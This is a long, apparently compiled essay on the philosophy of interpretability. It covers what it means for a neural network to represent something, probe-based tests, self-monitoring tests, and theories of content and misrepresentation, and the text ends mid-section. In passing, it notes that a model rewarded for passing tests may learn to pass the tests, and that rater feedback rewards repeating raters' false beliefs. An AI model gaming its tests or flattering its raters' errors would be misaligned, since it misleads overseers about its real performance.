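# Criteria for Attributing Internal Representations to Neural Networks: Probes and Self-Monitoring Tests

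## What it means for a network to represent something

An artificial neural network is a program that computes an output from an input through many simple calculations, using numerical settings that come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Researchers often explain what a network does by saying that it represents some property of its input, such as the truth of a sentence or an error in a step of reasoning. Lie detectors for language models depend on such claims. Two kinds of test are relevant to these claims. In one, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's internal activity. In the other, they check whether the system itself can detect and correct its errors about the property.

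*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which engineers adapt BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. They use CoLA, a set of 10,657 labelled English sentences taken from published work in linguistics (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*). The model wrongly labels one of these sentences, "John danced waltzes across the room", as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb.

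The researcher's explanation, that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb, is plausible. The word can be a verb ("she waltzes well") or a noun ("he wrote waltzes"), and if it were a verb here, the sentence would have two verbs in a row with nothing to join them. But "danced" seldom takes an object, and "danced waltzes" is a rare phrase, so either fact could have led to the wrong label without any mistake about word class. To prefer the researcher's explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to take a word for a verb, and what inside BERT would make that true. Harding allows that no explanation of this kind may ever be true of such models. The only correct accounts may describe either arithmetic on lists of numbers or just which inputs produce which outputs. Even someone who believes this needs an idea of what it would mean for a model to represent something.

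### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text by predicting tokens, which are words or parts of words. BERT learned mainly by filling in words that its trainers had hidden, while the models behind today's chatbots learn by predicting the next token. During training, a program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error slightly. The weights are numbers that set how strongly one part of the calculation affects another. In Harding's example, BERT is then trained further on CoLA's labels, together with a small classifier at its end.

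The network processes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that engineers also call this a hidden state or a residual stream.) At the bottom of the stack, the activation for "waltzes" reflects only the word and its position. Higher up, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens, so the activation for "waltzes" after "danced" differs from the one after "she". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with "bank", whose activation shifts towards the riverside sense when "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby. In the adapted BERT, the added classifier turns an activation from the final layer into two probabilities, one for "grammatical" and one for "ungrammatical".

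Nouns and verbs are not part of this description. No engineer wrote a rule about them or reserved a place for them in the lists of numbers. If BERT has a state that concerns word class, training produced it, and researchers have to find it.

### The loose sense and the strict sense

In machine learning, "representation" often just means "activation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, follows the philosopher William Ramsey in complaining that practitioners apply the term to practically anything in the causal chain between a network's input and its output. By that usage, BERT has a representation of "waltzes" at every layer, and so does an untrained network with random weights. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend the usage as productive engineering shorthand. They object when people draw larger conclusions from it, because it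 doesn't specify what connects an internal state to the thing it is supposed to be about.

The researcher's explanation needs the strict sense because it requires some state in BERT to have been about the word class of "waltzes", to have had the content *verb*, and to have been wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes representations in this sense as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. A state's content is what it is about, or what it presents as being the case, and the state misrepresents when it presents something false as true. An activation considered only as a list of numbers computed from the weights and the input cannot misrepresent anything, and it can be wrong about word class only if something makes it a state about word class.

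### Information carried, information usable, information used

Much of the disagreement over what counts as a representation comes from people setting different requirements between those two extremes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these requirements into three levels.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, meaning that the two are statistically related. Yetman measures this information with the standard quantity, mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose "waltzes" is a noun in half of a set of sentences and a verb in the rest, so the uncertainty about its class is one bit. An on-off state in the network that always matches the class carries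 the whole bit. A state that matches nine times in ten, for nouns and verbs alike, carries about 0.53 bits, and one that is on equally often for nouns and verbs carries none.

Researchers working at Level 1 can ask which layers carry information about word class, and can compare networks, without first agreeing on a theory of representation. However, they cannot identify errors. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches to the wrong side of things, yet their visual system carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, because the flipped image varies with the scene just as regularly. Information also does not determine what a state is about. A state in BERT might switch on both for verbs and for nouns that look like verbs, and so carry information about both groups. If its content is "verb or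 verb-like noun", then its response to "waltzes" was correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Level 1 also doesn't explain what a network's layers are for, since processing can preserve or lose information about the input but cannot add any. The signal leaving the retina already carries the identity of the object in view, but in a form that almost nothing downstream could read directly. Later stages of the visual system rearrange the signal until the identity is easy to read. Level 2 therefore also requires that the information be relevant to the system's task and in a format that a later stage could use. Researchers commonly test the format with linear decoding, checking whether a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation is enough to tell, for instance, nouns from verbs.

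Word class can be read from a network's activations. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of two language models to separate the noun and verb uses of individual words such as "walk". To make the task harder, they first removed the direction that separates nouns from verbs in general. The classifiers were still right 90 percent of the time on one model and 94 percent on the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The part of the activation that these classifiers read was almost absent at the bottom layer and grew with depth, as one would expect if the network has to work out the class from context. The study did not include BERT, but it is realistic to look for a readable noun-verb state in BERT at "waltzes".

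At Level 2, whether a state is in error depends on the task it is assumed to perform. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If the brain's face area responded to outlets just as it does to faces, one could describe it as an accurate detector of "faces or outlets". But if its task is assumed to be detecting other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. Similarly, a state that indicates *verb* at "waltzes" is wrong if its task is to separate verbs from nouns. The researcher supplies this assumption, and Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about which task to assume. Level 2 also leaves open whether the rest of the network uses the state.

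That last question belongs to Level 3, which requires a representation to have a causal effect on later processing or on behaviour. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system carry information about direction, but only those where an intervention changes the judgement count at this level. The matching experiment on BERT would alter the activation at "waltzes" to resemble a noun's, leave the sentence unchanged, and test whether the label flips to "grammatical". A flip would favour the researcher's explanation over the ones about "danced", which give no reason to expect it. If the label didn't change, the noun-verb information may have been readable from the activation without contributing to the mistake.

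Researchers can also ask at Level 3 whether later stages misuse a correct state, which is one way to describe what happens to someone wearing prism glasses. The activation at "waltzes" might correctly mark a noun, and the later layers might still output "ungrammatical". In that case BERT did not misrepresent the word's class, so the researcher's explanation is false, even though the output is the same either way.

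Knowing that a system uses a state does not settle what the state represents. Physiologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain mediates its response to passing prey, but scholars still dispute whether the activity there represents frog food or small moving objects. Level 3 also excludes states that will matter only later, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound but does not yet understand. For reasons like these, Baker and colleagues treat the levels as suited to different research projects and decline to rank them.

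Philosophers who use the strict sense of representation usually require several of these conditions together. Yetman requires that a state carry information about a feature, that the system be able to exploit that information, that doing so enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal role in that behaviour. Harding requires information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Published evidence tends to meet a weaker standard. In Baker and colleagues' informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers placed their thinking about representation at a higher level than their published work, and none did the reverse. The "waltzes" explanation also makes it easy to claim more than the evidence supports, because it is a claim about use and error, and the easiest evidence to get for it is a successful decoding.

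### Two tests

To build a probe for word class, researchers collect sentences in which they know whether a given word is a noun or a verb, record the activation at that word, and train a small classifier to predict the class from the activation alone. They test it on sentences that they kept out of its training. Suppose they then apply it to "waltzes" in a sentence where the word is a noun, and it outputs "verb". They have found a mismatch between the network's state and the facts, unless the probe itself is wrong, as a probe with 94 percent accuracy is in about one case in seventeen. The comparison takes place outside BERT, which supplies only the activation. The researchers chose the property, supplied the labels and knew the right answer.

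Researchers often report the quality of a probe as an AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for verbs gives two verbs the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two nouns the scores 0.6 and 0.2. The verb scores higher in three of the four verb-noun pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the cases. Someone still has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive, as Google's teaching page *Classification* explains.

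Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used this measure on a probe for grammaticality. They trained the probe on ordinary English sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On CoLA, the source of the "waltzes" sentence, the probe separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the models' own probabilities for them did. On Swedish sentences, the English-trained probe for Gemma-2-9B reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the model's probabilities. An observer with a probe can therefore find a distinction in a network that the network's ordinary output shows much less clearly.

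A self-monitoring test checks whether the model itself detects, without being told, that its state or answer is wrong and changes what it does. Harding's BERT has no chance to do this because it outputs a label and stops. A model that writes out its reasoning has that chance. For example, it might call the sentence ungrammatical because of two adjacent verbs, then work out what John danced and withdraw the verdict. The correction would be weaker evidence of self-monitoring if a user had first written "are you sure?", because the question is a hint.

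A correct answer to the question "is this sentence grammatical?" is weaker evidence still. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with the probabilities the same models assign to sentences, and concluded that the models fail to introspect. If that is right, according to *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), a capable model's explicit judgements rely on a different facet of its knowledge of language from the one it uses to generate text. Such a model could answer correctly and still have an uncorrected error in the state that shaped its earlier output.

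The two tests may therefore answer different questions. A probe could read *verb* at "waltzes", and an intervention could confirm that this state produced the wrong label, while the model never revises anything. The observer can then see the error, but the model does not respond to it as an error. A model could also correct itself using information in a format that the probe cannot read. Baker and colleagues observe that a representation is always useful *to* some user, which may be a later stage of processing, the whole system or a scientist outside it. For example, an engineer can turn recordings of someone's brain activity into a password, whatever that activity does in the brain. A probe makes the researcher a user of the activation. The philosopher Mark Bickhard holds that a state cannot represent anything *for the system* if the system could never find it to be wrong. *Error detection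 is not necessary for representation* rejects such a requirement as unmotivated and too strong.

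## Arguments that representation is correspondence, and the problem of error

Bickhard's requirement is a reaction to a simpler idea, that an internal state represents whatever it is reliably related to, for example by correlation. Views of this kind are called correspondence accounts.

One argument for explaining representation by correspondence starts from a regress. The sentence "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" means what it does because English speakers understand it in a certain way. But their understanding consists of mental states, which need content too. If those states get their content from interpretation by further mental states, the explanation never ends. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, concludes that some states must have content in their own right. Correlation is an obvious candidate for the source of that content, because smoke carries information about fire whether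 or not anyone interprets the smoke. Researchers can also measure correlation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that if representing is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world. They cite accurate probes as evidence that the models' activations carry the information.

### A state that is never wrong

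The philosopher Fred Dretske made this idea precise in 1981. On his definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a state carries the information that P exactly when it makes P certain, so that under suitable background conditions P has a probability of 1 whenever the state occurs. Other philosophers require only that the state raise the probability of P. On the simplest correspondence account, a state represents whatever it carries information about.

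Suppose someone looks out of a window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse, a kind of case that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. Suppose also that a state in this person switches on for every horse, and for every cow seen at night, but never for a cow seen by day. Of 100 animals that pass the window, 45 are horses, 5 are cows at night and 50 are cows by day. The state switches on 50 times, 45 of them for a horse. The probability of a horse, given the state, is therefore 0.9, which falls short of Dretske's standard. The probability of "a horse or a cow at night", given the state, is 1, which meets it.

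Relaxing the standard doesn't help. The state raises the probability of a horse from 0.45 to 0.9, but it also raises the probability of "a horse or a cow at night" from 0.5 to 1. It shares about 0.76 bits of mutual information with the presence of a horse and a full bit with the longer description. By these measures the longer description fits better, and if that is the content, then the person at the window made no mistake, because the animal was a horse or a cow at night.

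The same reasoning works for any state. If we join all the conditions that trigger it with "or", the state correlates perfectly with the combined condition. A state whose content depends on correlation alone can therefore never be wrong. This is the disjunction problem, and the "waltzes" example above is an instance of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* credits Fodor with the best-known version of the problem, from 1984.

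According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Dretske's answer was that content is fixed during learning, so a state represents what it carries information about at the end of the period in which the subject learns it. If the person learned to recognise horses by day, the state occurred only with horses, and the later response to a cow at night is an error. But a cow at night would have set off the state during the lessons too, and the lessons contained none only by luck. An image classifier trained only on pictures of animals in daylight has the same problem. It made no mistakes about cows at night during training, but nothing in that training would have prevented them.

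### Repairs, tested on the cow at night

Fodor's own repair, first published in 1987, compares the causal links. Horses trigger the state, and so do cows at night, but the cows do so only because they look like horses in the dark. If horses stopped triggering the state, cows at night would stop too. But if someone installed a lamp and the cows stopped triggering it, horses would still trigger the state. The link from cows depends on the link from horses, but not the other way round, so Fodor concludes that the state means "horse". He called this asymmetric dependence. It counts the response to a cow at night as an error without appealing to history or purpose.

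It is less clear that the dependence runs this way. Perhaps horses and cows both trigger the state only by presenting a horse-like outline. Then, by Fodor's own test, the state represents that outline, and it was correct when the cow triggered it. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that defenders of the theory must show that the laws governing actual thinkers' mental symbols satisfy the condition, not just that hypothetical cases do.

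One could try this on a network by editing its weights so that horses no longer trigger the state, then showing it cows at night. But the result would depend on the edit. Removing the response to horse-like outlines would also stop cows from triggering the state, while removing only the response to horses in daylight would not. Fodor's theory needs a principled reason to prefer one edit over the other.

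Ruth Millikan instead addresses the problem of error by appealing to history. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals to survive and so explains why hearts exist. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops is failing to perform it. Teleosemantic theories extend this idea to content. Papineau's general rule applies when some part of a system, the consumer, responds to a state with behaviour that has a purpose. The content of the state is the condition under which the behaviour would achieve that purpose.

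Suppose a person sees a cow through a window, and the resulting state leads them to fetch a bridle. Fetching a bridle is useful only if there is a horse outside, so the state means "horse" and is false because the animal is a cow.

On this view a state can be false most of the time. Papineau uses the example of vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the alarm call for "eagle". Suppose that the callers are jumpy and that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. The call still means "eagle", because looking up benefits the monkeys only when there is an eagle. If correlation determined meaning, the call would mean something closer to "cloud".

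A commenter on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, questions whether history rules out the content "horse or cow at night". If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never worked against responding to one. Papineau's rule can meet this objection because it bases content on what made the behaviour beneficial, not on which responses selection weeded out. But the resulting content depends on the behaviour. If the state only makes people keep their distance from a large animal, the behaviour works as well for a cow as for a horse, and the content is more like "large animal".

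Other teleosemantic theorists would judge the same case differently. Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state represents the feature it has the function of responding to, so a toad's prey-detecting state represents small, dark, moving things rather than food. On her view, the state at the window might represent a horse-like outline, and responding to the cow would not be an error. History therefore makes error possible, but it doesn't determine whether this case is an error.

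The same reader suggests looking at future selection. If a friend points to the animal's horns and says it was a cow, and the state then stops responding to cows at night, the earlier response counts as a malfunction. The drawback is that whether the state is wrong tonight depends on whether the friend speaks up tomorrow.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 version is also historical, but the history can be shorter. On his account, a state's content comes from its role in explaining how a system succeeds at a task, and either evolution or learning from feedback can establish the task. Suppose a child learns to name animals from a parent's corrections, and one of the child's internal states leads to praise because it correlates with horses. That correlation explains the child's success, so the state means "horse", and the child is wrong to call a cow a horse at night. Now suppose the parent also mistakes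 the cow for a horse in the dark and praises the child's answer. Part of the child's success then comes from responding to a cow.

### Text or the world

Training a network is a form of learning from feedback, so Shea's version applies to networks more easily than a version that requires biological evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein describe training as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from helping to reduce the network's prediction error. If activations can acquire functions this way, they can also malfunction. Whether those functions concern the world or only text is still disputed.

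The difficulty resembles one that Landau and Keren describe for vision. A pattern of reflected light and an image on the retina come between a dog and the brain's response to it, and the response correlates with all three. The chain is longer for a language model, running from an animal to a person who sees it, then to a sentence, and finally to tokens. Training on next-token prediction rewards matching the tokens. If a writer mistook a cow for a horse and wrote "horse", training rewards the model for predicting "horse", and a state that tracked the actual animal would make the prediction worse. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) holds that defenders of a teleosemantic account have to show that the model has functions directed at particular things in the world, and that representing those things helps to fulfil them.

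*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that current models have serious trouble meeting this requirement. According to the paper, training on text alone produces activations that represent statistics about which words occur together. Further training on human judgements (fine-tuning) redirects them towards what people believe, as expressed in text and ratings. Neither stage makes them represent the world itself. The paper adds that, at least for understanding, a system may be competent about the world without states directed at it.

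The main opposing argument comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026). For a state to represent something in the world, they require it to carry information about that thing and to have a history of selection for carrying it. They argue that text can supply the information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because a chain of testimony connects them to it, and a language model adds a further link to such a chain. They concede that predicting the next token is a goal within language, so the required history of selection has to come from something else.

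Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models acquire the function of producing true statements mainly through fine-tuning. Human raters rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. The language model's success now depends on how the world is, so on their view it acquires this function and misrepresents when it produces a false statement. They add that a model can have this function without being accurate, just as prey animals' alarm calls have the function of signaling predators even though many are false alarms.

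Their answer to the worry about indirectness is convincing, since a thought can be about uranium even if the thinker learned about uranium only from a textbook. The step from ratings to truth is weaker, because raters reward what they believe. Training can't separate truth from raters' beliefs where the two agree, and it rewards the beliefs where they differ. This is the disjunction problem again, but the choice is now between "true" and "true, or false but believed by raters" instead of between "horse" and "horse or cow at night". The comparison with false alarms doesn't solve it, because a monkey gains nothing by looking up at a cloud, while a model that repeats a rater's misconception gets the full reward, like the child at the dark window.

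Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, raises a related objection. Teleosemantics gained its credibility by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for success at tasks such as feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and any connection with the world this gives them is derived from the raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply, as they do about testimony, that a state can depend on other people for its content and still have that content whether or not anyone interprets it. This defends inherited content, but it doesn't show that the state represents the fact rather than the rater's opinion of it. The problem is less serious when training rewards a model for writing programs that run correctly, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, although the model may then acquire the function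 of passing the tests.

Writing about their paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that prediction alone can be enough for representation in tightly constrained domains. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game benefits from tracking the position on the board, because the position determines which moves are legal. However, Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of such a game are rather like a grammar, so it is a large step from representing board positions to representing horses and cows.

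Models also contain map-like structures. For example, the activations for two colour words are more alike when the colours themselves are more alike. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that such a correspondence isn't enough to give a model's activations real-world content. The model must also use the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task, and the obstacle is again that a text-only model's tasks seem to concern text. The paper still considers real-world content possible and treats the question as empirical.

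The fact that a language model is trained to predict tokens isn't enough to dismiss this possibility. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) calls that inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does. A model might predict "horse" using a state that tracks the animals in a story. But finding such a state wouldn't settle the teleosemantic dispute, which is about what the state is *supposed* to track.

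### Functions that come from deployment

Training history may be the wrong basis for assigning functions, since it gives such an uncertain answer. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) starts instead from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. A system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded something else.

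The paper argues that engineers' intentions can give functions to the parts of a network, even though engineers usually have no idea what the individual parts do. A component's function is whatever it does to contribute to the purpose of the whole. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the minerals had the function of forming plates because that is how they served this purpose.

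This proposal gives a clear verdict on the cow at night, but the verdict depends on the user. If a stable uses an image classifier to count its horses, a state that responds to a cow at night fails to do its part, and so misrepresents. If a carmaker installs an identical copy to brake for large animals, the same response is a success. The proposal's defence is that interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, usually want to explain how a model performs at its current job, even though its training may have stabilised different roles.

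That is a good reason to use deployment functions in an engineering report, but they are less suited to the original philosophical problem of explaining how a state can have content without an interpreter. Deployment functions depend on people's intentions, which are themselves states with content. In the dialogue with Wentworth, Petersen compares a language model's false statement with a false sentence in Wikipedia, which is false only because of how people interpret it. The classifier in the stable is wrong by the owner's standard, but a naturalistic theory aims to explain how a state could be wrong by its own standard.

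### A network whose weights arose by chance

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" behaves like the original but has no evolutionary or personal past. In the equivalent case for networks, a random number generator fills a file with weights that happen to match those of a trained model exactly. (For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, the odds are one in 2 to the power of 16 billion.) Given the same input, both networks compute the same activations and produce the same probabilities, so any probe scores identically on both.

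The simplest correspondence account treats the two networks alike because their states correlate with the same things. Fodor's does too if the causal links in both have the same pattern of dependence. On Millikan's account, the chance network has no selected functions, so none of its states represents a horse or can misrepresent one. Dretske's account has the same result because it appeals to a learning period, which the chance network never had.

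Shea takes a middle position. As Landau and Keren explain, he accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that Swampman can acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. Many deployed networks have fixed weights and cannot learn in quite this way, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can acquire temporary functions from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. If so, the chance network could begin a conversation with no content and have some by the end. On the deployment view, it would have content as soon as someone started using it.

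In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a participant named Ramana objects to the historical verdict. Ramana argues that a "swamp heart" that arose by chance still pumps, and that denying it has the function of pumping loses sight of why anyone cared about functions. The objection is persuasive if the goal is to predict behaviour, since the trained network and its chance twin would behave identically. A defender of the historical view can reply that it was meant to explain why some responses count as mistakes, not to predict behaviour, and that a list of what a network does doesn't include a standard for what counts as a mistake.

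The case is far-fetched, but it matters in practice. If content depends on history, even a perfectly accurate probe cannot establish content from activations alone. An evaluator would also need to know what the training rewarded.

### Mixed meaning or a mistake

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the disjunction problem to interpretability research. Suppose researchers find an activation pattern that appears for horses and sometimes for cows at night. They may describe it as polysemantic, meaning that it represents several things, but it may instead represent only horses and sometimes misrepresent a cow as a horse. Wentworth and Petersen claim that correlational methods cannot distinguish these cases, because the pattern appears at the same times in both. They suggest asking what training optimised the pattern to do, although Wentworth isn't committed to this solution.

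Their claim about correlation follows from the argument at the window and seems hard to avoid, but their suggested remedy is more doubtful. Another reader asks why training should give any single component a clear function. A network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to an unrelated mix of things, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and the back legs of tarantulas, as long as it had enough components in the right arrangement. Training would then have selected the whole arrangement, and there might be no fact about what any one component was for.

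Another commenter locates error in the predictions that a state leads to. Suppose an observer is about to shine a torch on the animal. If the state leads the observer to expect a brown coat or black and white patches with equal probability, then "horse or cow at night" fairly describes its meaning. If the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the observer was objectively wrong. This account doesn't require an evolutionary past, so it applies equally to the chance network. The commenter considers this an advantage, because people can be right or wrong about whether something is a star or a comet, even though the difference didn't affect their ancestors' survival.

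Wentworth's own example shows how this could work in a network. An image generator starts from a noisy picture of a cow at night and removes the noise step by step. If it fills in a mane and a horse's head, it treated the animal as a horse. If it produces something between a cow and a horse, its internal state had a mixed meaning. To tell which meaning the state had, researchers have to look at what the rest of the network does with it, so the commenter's reply doesn't refute Wentworth and Petersen's point about purely correlational methods.

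The reply works less well for language models, whose predictions are about text. Petersen observes that a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be succeeding by its own standard, if those are the words that come next. When a story's narrator mistakes a cow for a horse, a model that predicts "horse" has predicted the text correctly. Its prediction would fail only if it also predicted, say, that the animal will accept a saddle, and the story contradicted this.

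Researchers can also mistake a fault in their instrument for a fault in the network. A commenter who supervises interpretability research gives the example of a "cat" feature that also responds to raccoons. The method that extracted the feature may have introduced this confusion, and the network's real cat detector may never make it. Or the detector may make the error and a later layer may correct it, so the network as a whole is not mistaken. The same commenter proposes training small models under conditions that reward imperfect detectors, for instance by penalizing a false alarm less than a miss. Researchers would then know in advance which responses were errors, and could check whether their methods identify them. But this knowledge would still belong to the researchers, and Bickhard objects that all of these accounts let a state be wrong even if the system could never find out.

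## The argument that a system must be able to detect its own errors

Suppose that evolution gave a state in a frog's brain the content "fly", and that a pebble rolling past switches the state on. On a historical theory of content, the state is false even if nothing that later happens to the frog could reveal the mistake. Most theorists agree that a representation must be capable of error, and this state meets that condition. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, also requires that the error be "detectable by the agent or system that is doing the representing", a condition he calls system-detectable error.

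Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, requires only that a system be able to detect errors in its representations "however fallibly and occasionally". A system that misses nearly all of its errors still meets this requirement if it is able to detect one.

The argument runs as follows.

1. A state is a representation only if it can be true or false.
2. A state is a representation *for* someone only if it can be true or false for them. (A note in Finnish represents something for its author, but not for a reader who knows no Finnish.)
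3. A system has original representation, the kind that doesn't depend on an observer, user or designer, only if its states can be true or false for the system itself.
4. A state can be true for a system only if it can also be false for that system.
5. A state can be false for a system only if the system could, at least in principle, detect that it is false.
6. Therefore a system has original representation only if it could detect errors in its own representations.

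The step from falsity to detection in premise 5 is open to doubt because "false for the system" also has a looser reading. A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is still standing will suffer for the error even without noticing it, and in that sense the belief is false for the driver. Bickhard needs the stricter reading, which requires detection. He defends it on the practical ground that an error can guide what a system does next only if the system registers it. Without registering its errors, he argues, a system could neither correct its course towards a goal nor learn to represent anything new.

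### Comparisons that only an observer can make

Radical sceptics argue that people can never tell whether their own representations are true, because they would have to step outside their minds and compare the representations with the world. Bickhard thinks philosophers dismiss this argument too easily. If nobody could detect their own errors, learning would be impossible. He thinks theories that explain content by a relation between an inner state and the world imply that no system can tell whether its own representations are true.

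A scientist who records from a frog's eye can see that a certain pattern of nerve activity goes with a certain pattern of light. Bickhard, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, uses the term "observer semantics" for the mistake of concluding from this correlation that the activity represents the light for the frog. The scientist has access to both the activity and the light, while the frog has only the activity. Similarly, three dots stand for "s" in Morse code only for people who already know both the dots and the letters. Someone who trains a probe is in the scientist's position, with access to both the network's activations and what they correlate with, while the network has only the activations.

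Fodor's asymmetric dependence adds facts about what would happen if, say, horses stopped triggering a state, which an observer might be able to establish but the system can't. Bickhard also offers the counterexample of a poison molecule that mimics one of the body's transmitters, docks on a cell and sets off the cell's normal response. The poison can do this only because the transmitter can, while the transmitter's effect doesn't depend on the poison's, so the case fits Fodor's structure. Yet the cell has not misrepresented anything, even though something has gone wrong in it.

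Appealing to selection history also fails on this argument, because a frog can't look up what its ancestors' states responded to and so can't use that history to detect its own errors. Even if it could look this up, it would have to compare the record with what is in front of it now, and it was supposed to use the state itself to find that out. Bickhard also objects that history makes no difference to how an animal works at present, which is similar to Ramana's objection about the swamp heart.

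### What the frog can check

The positive model starts from the problem of choosing what to do. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard imagines a frog with two flies and a worm to eat and a hawk's shadow passing overhead. It could flick its tongue at any of the prey or jump into the water. It can't do everything at once, so something inside it has to keep track of the possible actions and select one.

Suppose that processing in a frog's eyes and brain ends in state A rather than state B. State A usually occurs when a fly is in a certain position, but the frog doesn't need to represent that fact. A only needs to set up an indication that a certain tongue flick is now possible. Bickhard compares the indication to a pointer in a computer program, which picks out a subroutine without describing it. Another pointer links the flick to the internal state it should end in, such as the state that normally follows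 swallowing food. If the frog is hungry and no hawk is nearby, it selects the flick because of that outcome and acts. If it doesn't then enter the indicated state, the indication was false, and this failure occurs inside the frog, where it can change what the frog does next.

The indication is true if a tongue flick in the frog's surroundings would lead to that outcome. Nothing in the frog specifies what those surroundings must be like, so Bickhard calls the content implicit. He also accepts the surprising consequence that the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, but doesn't represent flies. State A puts the frog in contact with a fly, but on his view a state's content is not the thing it is in contact with.

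The outcome has to be internal. If the frog had to check for "a fly in my stomach", it would already need to represent flies and stomachs, and the explanation of representation would be circular. A system's internal state can affect its later processing without the system representing that state. This also answers the sceptic. The frog never has to compare an inner state with the world, because the world helps to determine which inner state the frog ends up in.

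Reaching a different state is a failure only if the frog was supposed to reach the indicated one. Bickhard can't appeal to natural selection to say what was supposed to happen, so he appeals to how some systems keep themselves going. A candle flame, for example, produces the heat it needs to keep burning, and the heat draws in fresh oxygen. On his account, a process serves a function if it helps to maintain a system like this, which would stop if cut off from its surroundings. The frog's indications serve a function because good ones help to keep it alive.

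On this account, even a heart that arose by chance has a function if it helps keep an animal alive. The account fits language models badly, because a model's weights persist whatever it outputs. A company may withdraw a model that performs poorly, but that model has failed by the company's standard, and it is hard to say what would count as a failure for the model itself.

Representing an object is also much more complex than a tongue flick, and Bickhard borrows from the psychologist Jean Piaget to explain it. A child can look at a toy block, turn it over, drop it or chew it, and each of these actions leaves the others available. This web of possible actions survives when the child puts the block away in a toy box, but not when the block burns. Bickhard proposes that representing an object, in its simplest form, means having such a web of indications about possible actions.

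### A circuit with error units

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, take up Bickhard's requirement and sketch a small neural circuit that could meet it. Their example is salt, which looks white when someone looks at it, tastes salty when someone tastes it, and makes people thirsty if they eat too much. Each circumstance forms a pattern with the property salt shows in it, and the parts of a pattern should occur together or not at all. If someone tastes the substance and there is no salty taste, the pattern is only half complete, which is evidence that the substance isn't salt.

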